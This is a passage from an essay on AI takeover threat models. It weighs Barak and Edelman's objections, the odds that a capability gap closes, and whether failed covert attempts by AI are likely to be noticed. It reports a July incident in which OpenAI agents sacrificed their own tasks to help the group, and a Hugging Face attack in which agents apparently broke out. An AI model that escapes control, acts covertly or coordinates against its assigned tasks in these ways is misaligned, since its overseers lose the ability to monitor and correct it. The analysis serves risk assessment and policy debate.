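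They supported this with test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Doctors averaged 7.4, chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees 6.7 and mayors 6.2, yet those chief executives earned about three times as much as the doctors. If cognitive ability were decisive in long-term leadership, leaders should come from the very top of the range. The scores are suggestive, but they are little evidence of how a thousand fast, cooperating planners would do against one board of directors, because all the people in the data think at about human speed and none can make copies of themselves.

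Barak and Edelman also thought that long tasks would be hard to train for. If every step has some chance of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching a reward falls exponentially with the number of steps. At the time, reinforcement learning had rarely succeeded outside games and other simple settings.

AI developers have since made much more progress on software than this suggests, largely because agents can now recover from mistakes that would once have stopped them. But Barak and Edelman count writing a piece of software as a short-term goal however long it takes, because somebody can evaluate the software on its own merits. Their claim was about strategies that nobody can judge until years later. Agents are still weak at strategic judgement, so that part of the argument has held up better.

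The July incident is harder to reconcile with another of their claims, that a model trained to do well on each task separately would not accept a low score now for the sake of better results later. Some of the July agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but might help the group. This may be because OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate. If so, the behaviour came from an ability that the developer wanted.

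Finally, Barak and Edelman argued that a hostile AI system would face people who also have powerful AI, which they could use to find security flaws or monitor other systems. This remains a strong objection to arguments that pit AI against unaided humans. But it depends on people using and trusting these tools, and OpenAI had not been watching its July tests closely.

### Why a gap today need not last

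If all five premises are true today, AI systems currently lack something they need for a takeover. But the gap will last only if the premises stay true, and several of them depend on decisions that a company or government could quickly reverse. If the gap had a 15% chance of closing each year, it would have a 44% chance of lasting five years and a 20% chance of lasting ten.

A takeover depends on the level an ability has reached, even if the system's other abilities are far ahead of it. AI systems may remain far better at programming than at deception for decades, because their programming keeps improving too. That gap would not protect anyone once the systems were good enough at deception, and comparing an ability with stronger ones can make it look weaker than it is.

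Nobody has a reliable way to predict when a weak ability will become good enough. In his debate with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee gives Waymo as an example of slow progress. Its driving software already handled 99% of cases correctly about ten years ago, but it proved very hard to predict how long the company would need to reach 99.99%. Covert action may be similar, because rare mistakes are what get an agent caught.

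Recent forecasts have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. In January 2026 Cotra gave only a 20% chance that the best time horizon would exceed about 40 hours by the end of the year. By November METR was reporting success on tasks of about that length, though with a new set of tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Forecasting is difficult partly because companies have stronger models in-house than outsiders can test.

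A gap that closes late is still useful because it gives developers time to improve their monitoring and governments time to write rules. If the gap includes a weakness in covert action, people will also often notice when AI systems try something and fail. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 50% chance of visible failure, and otherwise fails unnoticed. The chance that people see a failure before any attempt succeeds is 50/(50 + 1), or 98%. If agents improve until each attempt has a 10% chance of success and a 10% chance of visible failure, that chance drops to 50%, so the warnings become less reliable as the danger grows.

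People also have to understand a warning when they get one. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, says she fundamentally misunderstood the incident when she began investigating, although OpenAI had already disclosed its involvement. She had thought that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one agent had started several others. She calls the attack a major warning and thinks it might be the last.

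The incident did change some minds. The economist Joshua Gans had long argued against slowing AI development until there was evidence of serious harm. In *It's worse*, Gans (2026) accepts that the incident is such evidence and that he now has to act on it, though he sees no good options. Platformer reported a new debate about whether lawmakers should quickly create ways to control the pace of development.

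Debate doesn't make anyone safer until it leads to action. If covert ability becomes good enough in two years, but it takes three to agree on rules, build the monitoring and get every leading company to use it, the gap will have given people a warning but too little time to act on it.
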